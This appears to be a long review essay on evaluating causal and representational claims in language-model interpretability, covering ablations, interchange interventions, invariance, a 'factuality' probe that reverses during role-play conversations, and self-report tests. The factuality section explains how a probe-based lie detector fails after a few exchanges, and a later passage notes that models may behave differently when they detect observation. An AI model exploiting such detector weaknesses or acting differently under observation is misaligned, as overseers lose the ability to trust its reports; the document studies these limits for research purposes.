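Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched six models from the GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen families for sparse autoencoder features that detect ungrammatical sentences. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, covering 13 grammatical phenomena. They ranked the features by how much more active each was on the ungrammatical sentences, set the top ones to zero, and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random features.

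If these features detect violations, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable to the model. Hardy and Padó set three conditions, and a phenomenon had to meet all of them in the same layer:

- The edit makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, and does so more than the random control.
- It leaves grammatical sentences almost unchanged, with no significant difference from the random control.
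- After the edit, the ungrammatical sentences are on average more probable than the grammatical ones, by a larger margin than after the random control.

Depending on the model, between 6 and 13 phenomena met the first condition with statistical significance, between 0 and 6 met the second, and between 1 and 5 met the third. Only one phenomenon met all three, and only in GPT-2.

Testing whether a model's features detect grammatical violations requires measuring how an edit affects grammatical sentences as well as ungrammatical ones. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, zeroing the top 15 features raised the average log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while zeroing random features lowered it by 0.02. But zeroing the top features also raised the log-probability of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so they seem to affect sentences in general.

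The third condition is stricter than the hypothesis requires, because it compares the probabilities after the edit instead of the changes the edit caused. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("these books"), the edit raised the probability of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and that of the grammatical ones by only 0.05. This result still failed the condition because GPT-2 had strongly preferred the grammatical sentences before the edit. The study is therefore good evidence against features that respond only to violations, but weaker evidence against features that respond mainly to them. Hardy and Padó note that the relevant information may be spread over several layers, in which case editing one layer at a time would miss it.

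### Editing one position and not another

Even when two positions in a text carry the same information, the model may use only one. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how models follow objects through instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Most of their experiments used CodeLlama-13B, an open model from Meta. From the activations at either "jar" or "2", probes could detect that the jar had left Box 2.

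The researchers then erased this "remove tag" by projection, one layer and one position at a time, in 100 cases that the model had answered correctly. Erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model list the jar among the box's contents again. Neither erasing nor reversing the tag at "2" had this effect. The edit at "2" serves as a control because it disturbs the same instruction in the same way. The researchers also checked that the model still listed the box's other contents.

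If the tag that matters is attached only to the object, the model should treat a removed object as gone from every box. Tang and colleagues tested this with new prompts, without editing activations. In some prompts, two boxes each contained a pill, and an instruction removed one pill. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the other pill 56% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 27% of the time. Erasing the tag restored the pill in about three quarters of these failures.

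In another kind of prompt, the models were told to put a removed object back into a box. CodeLlama left the object out 62% of the time, compared with 1% for the larger model. Erasing the tag corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. Tang and colleagues think CodeLlama also fails to put the two instructions in the right order, which erasing a tag can't fix.

### Separating a forwarded answer from a computed one

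He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, used an interchange intervention to find out which part of a network does a computation. They built a small language model with 6.9 million weights to test an idea from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which specialised processes use information from a shared channel. In the model, one module reads who holds each object, another reads where each person is, and the two modules communicate only through a shared channel.

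To answer "Where is the football?", the model must identify who has it and find that person's location. The first module might send the holder's name to the second, which then looks up the location in its own memory. If the first module can also read the locations, it might send the answer itself for the second to pass on. The model would fail without the channel in either case, so ablating the channel can't show which of the two it carries.

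He and Wu chose prompts for which the explanations predict different answers. In the first prompt, Jeff is in the room with the football, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill is in the kitchen with the football. They copied the first module's message from the run on the second prompt into the run on the first. If the second module doesn't use the message, the answer stays "room". If it passes on a finished answer, the answer becomes "kitchen". If it looks up Bill in its own memory, the answer becomes "hospital".

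Across four main models, the third kind of answer appeared in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97%) with the swap, compared with 0.4% without it. To check the test, He and Wu trained small networks designed to work in one way or the other, and the test classified all 4,096 cases correctly. In controls on four similar models with less training, nothing changed when they replaced a message with itself or replaced a message that no module reads.

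He and Wu also switched off the channel in these four less-trained models in three ways. Out of 512 questions that required both modules, the models answered:

| Channel | Right answers, by model |
|---|---|
| On | 332 to 404 |
| Zero ablation | 117 to 140 |
| Mean ablation | 115 to 131 |
| Resample ablation | 108 to 120 |

The conclusion that these questions depend on the channel therefore holds for every method. For questions that one module could answer alone, the results depended on the method. Zero and mean ablation changed the number of right answers by between −14 and +17, while resampling reduced it by between 8 and 76. An evaluator who only resampled might conclude that the models need the channel for these questions too, but the number probably fell because a message about another situation misled them.

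The size of the drop also overstates how much the missing information matters. One model fell from 332 correct answers to 117, but an ideal guesser with only the second module's memory would get about 271. The missing information therefore accounts for only about 61 of the 215 lost answers. The rest were lost because of how the model behaved with an empty channel.

### Do two tasks share machinery?

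An evaluator can also ablate the neurons that matter for one task and test the model on another. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for every pair of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers used gradients to estimate every neuron's importance and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced these neurons' outputs with their outputs on an altered version of the problem that had a different answer.

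When both tasks came from the same domain, accuracy on the second fell by 25.9 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 when they came from different domains:

| Neurons ablated | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

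Inserting activations from a problem with a different answer could mislead the model as well as remove information, but mean and zero ablation, which replace activations with an average or with zero, gave similar results. Vocabulary could also explain the separation between kinds of reasoning, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. But in GPT-2, which can represent these words but can't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from reasoning while the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another. Part of the pattern also remained after controlling for similarity of meaning.

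Tasks in different domains still share some important neurons. The overlap was 3.0%, compared with 12.9% for tasks within a domain and at most 0.1% for two random sets of the same size. A small drop in performance after ablating neurons doesn't rule out that tasks share them, because other neurons may have compensated.

### States the network never reaches

An edited state may be one that the network never produces by itself, and the network's response to it may then reveal little about how the network normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common editing methods produced states outside the natural range. Suppose a network's natural states all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the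 second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates can produce states outside the natural range for nearly any shape that range takes.

Some of these departures are harmless, since later layers may ignore the direction in which the state has moved. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways. In one of their toy networks, a positive score means class A. Natural examples of A score 0.25 or 0.5 through the first two of three units, natural examples of B score 0, and the third unit is inactive for both. Adding the average difference between the classes to one example of B raises its score to 0.5, entirely through the third unit. Because that unit plays no part in the network's normal decisions, the edit doesn't show what makes the network classify natural examples as A.

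An edit can also be harmless in one context but change the model's answer in another. This complicates steering, in which developers add a direction to a model's activations to influence its behaviour. The effect of steering can even reverse depending on the context.

Grant and colleagues partly address the problem by training the alignment between network and algorithm so that edited states stay close to natural ones with the same values. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, this reduced the divergence between edited and natural states without lowering interchange accuracy, as long as the extra training objective had a small weight. In toy experiments, alignments with less divergence also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they recommend reporting the divergence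 and repeating the edit in several contexts.

A hypothesis based on edits can also be tested without them. Tang and colleagues predicted failures that occurred in ordinary runs, where the network was in states it reaches without intervention. This supports their account of the remove tag more strongly than another successful edit would have.

### Other parts can compensate

After an ablation, the rest of the network may compensate for the missing component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

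A component's direct effect is what it contributes straight to the output, while its total effect also includes how later components respond to its removal. Suppose an attention head adds 2 units to the score for "Thursday", and later heads add 1.5 more units than usual when it is ablated. The head's direct effect is 2, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5. An evaluator who looked only at the total effect would underestimate what the head normally does.

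Self-repair is usually only partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it by resampling individual heads in several models. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but not enough to fully restore their contribution. Evaluators can measure both effects, or ablate the suspected backups together with the component.

Researchers can also replace a component's content instead of removing it, which can show that a model uses a component it could manage without. He and Wu found this in two models trained with a second route between the modules, so that either route was enough. When they zeroed the shared channel, the models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512, which alone would suggest that they barely used it. But copying in a message from another prompt produced the predicted new answer in 76 and 134 cases, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise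 of the same size.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction depends on a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a mapping of unlimited flexibility can match any neural network to any algorithm. A perfect match using such a mapping is therefore no evidence about how the network works, because the mapping may do the computation itself, as a flexible probe can.

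Most researchers allow only linear mappings, such as a rotation. This avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that the network encodes information linearly. Canby and colleagues found that nonlinear edits were more reliable in BERT's early and middle layers, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption there. Sutter and colleagues conclude that once nonlinear mappings are allowed, there is no principled way to trade off a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

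Some alignments can still be informative despite the proof, because a rotation has limited flexibility and can fail to fit. An evaluator can fix the type of mapping in advance, fit it on some prompts, and test it on others with different wording and different days. The evaluator can also repeat the procedure with an algorithm that gives the same answers by other steps, and with an untrained network. If either fits as well as the proposed algorithm does on the trained network, the good fit probably comes from the mapping. He and Wu's test doesn't require fitting a mapping, because the model's design determines where the message is. That is much harder to arrange in a large pretrained model, where the evaluator first has to find the state that carries the information.

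## Whether a result holds beyond the conditions tested

Suppose an evaluator changes the day in an assistant's saved note from Thursday to Friday, and the assistant then answers "Friday" in 90% of runs. The note affected the answer in that test, but it might not have if it had said "Sunday" or the user had just complained that the notes were out of date.

### Invariance

In *Making Things Happen*, Woodward calls a causal relation invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on the cause or when the background changes. Invariance comes in degrees. For example, doubling the force on a spring doubles how far it stretches, but only until the spring overstretches, and only while the temperature and other conditions stay within a certain range.

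The relation found for the note may not hold for other values of the intervention. The assistant might follow the note 90% of the time when it gives a day from Monday to Friday, but only 30% of the time when it gives "Sunday", because few dentists work on Sundays. The relation may also not hold under other background conditions, such as a longer conversation or a different system prompt. If the user has said that the notes are out of date, the assistant might follow "Friday" only 5% of the time.

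The original claim could still be true despite these failures, because Woodward requires an effect only under some background conditions. "The note affects the answer" can be true in one conversation and false in another, so it would be a mistake to report the effect without those conditions.

Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim studied when researchers can carry an effect measured in one setting over to another, a property they call transportability. In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how often each background b occurs:

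P\*(Y | do(X)) = Σ_b P(Y | do(X), b) × P\*(b)

P\* refers to the new setting. Suppose users complained about the notes in 10% of the test conversations but complain in 60% of real ones. The assistant followed the note in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 5% = 81.5% of the tests, but will follow it in only 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 5% = 39% of real conversations. The evaluator can work this out only after measuring the effect both with and without complaints, and only if nothing else that matters differs between the settings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on the internal workings of models has mostly not adopted these tools.

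### A "factuality" direction that reverses

Directions in activation space can lose their apparent meaning within a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for a direction that separates true answers from false ones in Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-weight version.

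They wrote yes/no questions on general topics, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "yes" correct for half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. They then trained a linear probe, or classifier, on the activations from 90% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

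To track the direction over a conversation, they computed a margin:

margin = Σ_q [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

Here φ is the classifier's score, which is higher for answers that look factual. If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means the classifier ranks false answers above true ones.

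In the first test, a user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the prompt included two examples of reversed answers. By the end of these three exchanges, the margin on new questions was negative. An "ethics" direction found in the same way also reversed. The classifier might therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

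To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the classifier on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so it had to find a direction that marked true answers in both cases. They then replayed two prewritten conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

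The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same during both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Right answers, empty prompt | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
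| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

The answer key for consciousness is open to dispute because it counts a denial of experience as factual, so the chakras conversation is better evidence.

The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Another model, Qwen3 14B, also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even with an empty prompt, so the researchers couldn't test it on the longer conversations.

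Fiction had a much weaker effect than the conversations. When the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model supplied one, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it more, but still much less than the conversations did. The stories differed from the conversations in content and form, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fictional framing. An evaluator could isolate it by presenting the same text once as the model's own statements and once as a character's lines in a story.

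Finally, the researchers steered the model with a different direction, taken from the activations just before the answer, that predicted whether the answer should be "Yes". In an empty prompt, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to the questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely. The consciousness conversation did not change the direction's effect. An edit that still works after one long conversation may therefore do the opposite after another.

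### Did the representation change, or did the direction never mean factuality?

The model may have kept the information about which answers were true but moved it to another direction. The old direction still classified the general questions correctly at the same point in the conversation, which is evidence that not all of the information moved. Only the information about chakras might have moved. An evaluator could check this by training a new classifier on other questions about chakras asked late in the conversation.

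The direction may instead have marked something that usually accompanies truth, perhaps what the current speaker believes. A person playing opposite day says "yes" while still believing the answer is no, so this explanation would fit a direction that marks true answers in the game. It would also fit the reversal, since a speaker who believes in chakras thinks the claims about them are true. And a storyteller does not believe the story is true.

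Two other results fit this reading. When the prompt was a script in which two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. When the researchers ended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin moved much of the way back but stayed negative. Lampinen and colleagues likewise attribute the changes to the model playing a role, rather than to a more fundamental change in its knowledge or beliefs.

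The direction may still represent factuality, with the model's assessment of the facts changing for as long as the role lasted. This reading and the reading that the direction represents the speaker's view make nearly the same predictions about yes/no questions put to the speaker. Their predictions differ when the truth and the speaker's view have different consequences. After the chakras conversation, for example, an evaluator could ask the model to write what a sceptical doctor would put in a textbook, and see which answers the direction marks there.

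The choice between the readings matters less to someone building a lie detector, because the detector fails under either one. A classifier that passed the opposite-day control still ranked false answers above true ones after a few exchanges on the wrong topic. The study covers few conversations. Because the classifier reads activations after the answer is in place, Lampinen and colleagues could not test whether the original direction affects what the model says.

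### From "this edit changed behaviour" to "the model represents X"

Suppose an evaluator edits a state inside the assistant so that it indicates Friday instead of Thursday, and the assistant answers "Friday". The conclusion that the state represents the day of the appointment depends on six premises:

1. The edit changed the answer in the prompts tested.
2. The change in the answer came from the information about the day, and not from damage or from something else the edit altered.
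3. The model uses this state in the same way when nobody edits it.
4. The state carries information about the day of the appointment, and not about something that varied with it in the tests, such as the last weekday mentioned.
5. The state plays the same role in the other situations that the conclusion covers.
6. The state can be wrong about the day.

The experiment establishes only the first. The second requires control edits, and none of the methods Canby and colleagues compared was reliable in every layer of BERT. For the third, the evaluator can check that the edited state resembles natural ones and predict errors in ordinary runs. The sixth is one of Harding's three conditions for representation, along with information and use.

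A result can also depend on which examples the evaluator compared. Joshi and colleagues argue that a label such as "honesty" describes a feature only relative to the set of examples used to find it. If every honest text in the set is also formal, the feature could just as well be called "formality". Adding the opposite-day questions to the factuality examples ruled out one such alternative label, but others remained.

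The fifth premise is about invariance, and the steering experiment shows that it can fail even when the first premise holds. If it fails, an evaluator can still draw a narrower conclusion. For example, an evaluator who has tested the edit only in short conversations can say that the state represents the day in short conversations, provided the other premises hold there.

### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

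Joshi and colleagues apply Pearl's three levels of causal question to research on model internals. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | What the researcher does | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predicts refusal from activations | Refusal can be decoded at this layer | Whether the model computes or represents refusal there |
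| Intervention | Replaces the activations and measures refusals | Changing this state changes refusals under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | Finds the change that would have caused refusal on one particular prompt | The change would have worked in that run | Whether it works on other prompts |

Being able to control a property of a model's output does not show that the model represents that property, though the two are often confused. If adding a direction makes a model more polite, researchers still have to show that the direction corresponds to a variable the model itself uses before they can say that the model represents politeness. Joshi and colleagues would look for an effect that carries over to other kinds of prompt, stays specific to politeness and combines predictably with the rest of the computation.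 The steering that reversed after the chakras conversation did not meet the first of these criteria.

They also hold that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without additional supervision. This seems too pessimistic for simple cases. A doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient, but an evaluator can run the same network on the same prompt twice and edit the activations in only one of the runs. If the software always picks the most probable token, the edited run shows what the answer would have been. They also raise the harder problem of deciding what should stay fixed. Later attention heads may compensate for an edit, so anyone who claims that a component was "necessary" has to say whether those heads were free to do so. They list the question of when an edited run gives the right counterfactual as an open problem.

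In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 compare the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of 185 claims, 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supported, usually by one level. Seven language models repeated the classification and agreed moderately well.

That figure depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. The study counted statements using "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual claims, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only "can be decoded from". Reclassifying 12 claims that rested entirely on such conventions lowers the share to 47.0%. The figure measures how easily a reader could be misled, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

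### Belief and acceptance

Claims that a model *believes* something need more support than claims that it represents something. The philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't establish such claims just by finding an internal state with the usual features of a belief. Other philosophers have proposed that such a state should be accurate, fit with related states, occur across many topics and guide behaviour, but Friedman and Duede object that acceptance, a different attitude, can meet much the same requirements.

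To accept something, in the sense the philosopher Michael Bratman introduced, is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence in court without believing in it. On the usual account, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. An evaluator could use this contrast to find out whether an assistant believes that the appointment is on Thursday:

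| Change | If it believes the appointment is on Thursday | If it only accepts this |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes "Thursday, I think" | It becomes less confident | It may still treat Thursday as settled |
| A mistake would now make the user miss a flight | It stays as confident as before | It may stop treating Thursday as settled |

The second row needs care, because a change in action when the stakes rise is compatible with belief. An assistant that is 90% confident in both cases may reasonably send a reminder without checking, but check before it books a flight. The evaluator should therefore also measure confidence, for example by asking the assistant how likely each day is. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that some philosophers think beliefs themselves are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones. On that view, variation across contexts would not rule out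 belief either.

Their argument implies that a probe trained on true and false sentences in a single setting can't distinguish the two attitudes. Internal evidence might still help if researchers vary the setting. An evaluator could run the four combinations of evidence and stakes and record the activations as well as the answers. A state that changed with the evidence but not with the stakes would be a better candidate for belief than one that changed with the stakes.

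### Behaviour first or internals first?

Friedman and Duede propose to start from behaviour, varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available and the earlier conversation, and observing what the model does. One of their examples is a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the topic, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Developers can use that result without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

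The general argument comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through an electric field, and researchers had long studied how they respond to signals that cover the whole body. Researchers later watched the fish catch prey and realised that those signals were mostly communication and that prey produce narrower ones. When they tested the narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

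Millière and Buckner worry that a model can behave well for the wrong reason. To find out what produces the behaviour, researchers have to change the model's internal states and check for the predicted effect. Their best example is a small model trained on Othello moves. Li and colleagues edited its activations to indicate a different board position, and its predicted moves changed to match.

Li and colleagues labelled the board's pieces black and white, and needed nonlinear probes to read it. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, a linear probe worked. Millière and Buckner see this as progress, since simple edits along the new directions also changed the model's moves. Friedman and Duede take the sensitivity to labels as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. Both points seem right. Researchers found the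 better labels by examining the model's internals, but nothing guarantees that they will think of the right labels for a concept as vague as truth.

The two sides also concede a good deal to each other. Friedman and Duede say that work on internals is worth pursuing, though they doubt that it is the largest part of the explanation. They accept that findings about behaviour in one context may not hold in another, and that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that their methods need access to the weights, can require enormous amounts of computation and may produce illusions of their own. They treat behaviour under controlled conditions as informative, and cite failures on unfamiliar tasks as a reason to doubt that language models have robust models of the world.

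Every intervention on activations also measures behaviour, because the outcome it records is the model's answer. The disagreement is about where to begin and how varied the tests should be. A developer deciding whether to release an assistant mainly needs to know how it behaves in many settings. In the CHIVE experiments, tools that read activations did not improve predictions about the effects of prompt edits. Internal evidence matters more when two explanations predict the same behaviour in every setting the developer can create. The reversals in Gemma are evidence against relying on a single test, whether behavioural or internal.

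### Asking the model what it would have done

In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad tested whether a model's reports of how a change would affect it depend on that change or on other material in the prompt. The test covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and used steering directions for joy, anger, fear and calm.

The models first answered questions while steered toward one emotion, such as joy, and again while steered toward another, such as anger. The unsteered model then had to say how it would answer if steered toward joy. In some prompts, it also saw example answers produced under anger. The measure was

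pull = S(report, anger answer) − S(report, joy answer)

where S is the overlap in content words, from 0 to 1. A positive value means that the report is closer to the wrong emotion. Each figure below averages 240 combinations of question and emotions:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |

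The question named the same intervention in both rows, so a report that depended only on that intervention should not have changed. Labels also mattered in a related test. The pull was close to zero when the models had to label the examples correctly, as coming from the other emotion. When they had to label them wrongly, as coming from the emotion in question, the pull rose to +0.094 in Gemma and +0.041 in Llama but stayed near zero in Qwen.

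A report identical to the joy answer would have scored between about −0.75 and −0.96, depending on the model, so the reports in the first row, made without misleading examples, were barely closer to the right answer than to the wrong one. The experiment therefore shows that these models' weak predictions are easy to shift, but not that an accurate self-report would be as easy to shift. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since two joyful answers can share few words.

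Konrad recommends that tests of self-reports vary the surrounding examples while keeping the intervention fixed, before treating accurate reports as evidence of self-knowledge. Accuracy can also mislead when the model reports on a state it is actually in. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines an experiment that contained only normal runs and runs with edited activations. The model's state was unusual in exactly the runs where its activations had been edited, so a model that detected only that its state was unusual would have scored just as well as one that detected the edit. An evaluator can separate the two by adding runs in which a strange prompt makes the state unusual without any edit.
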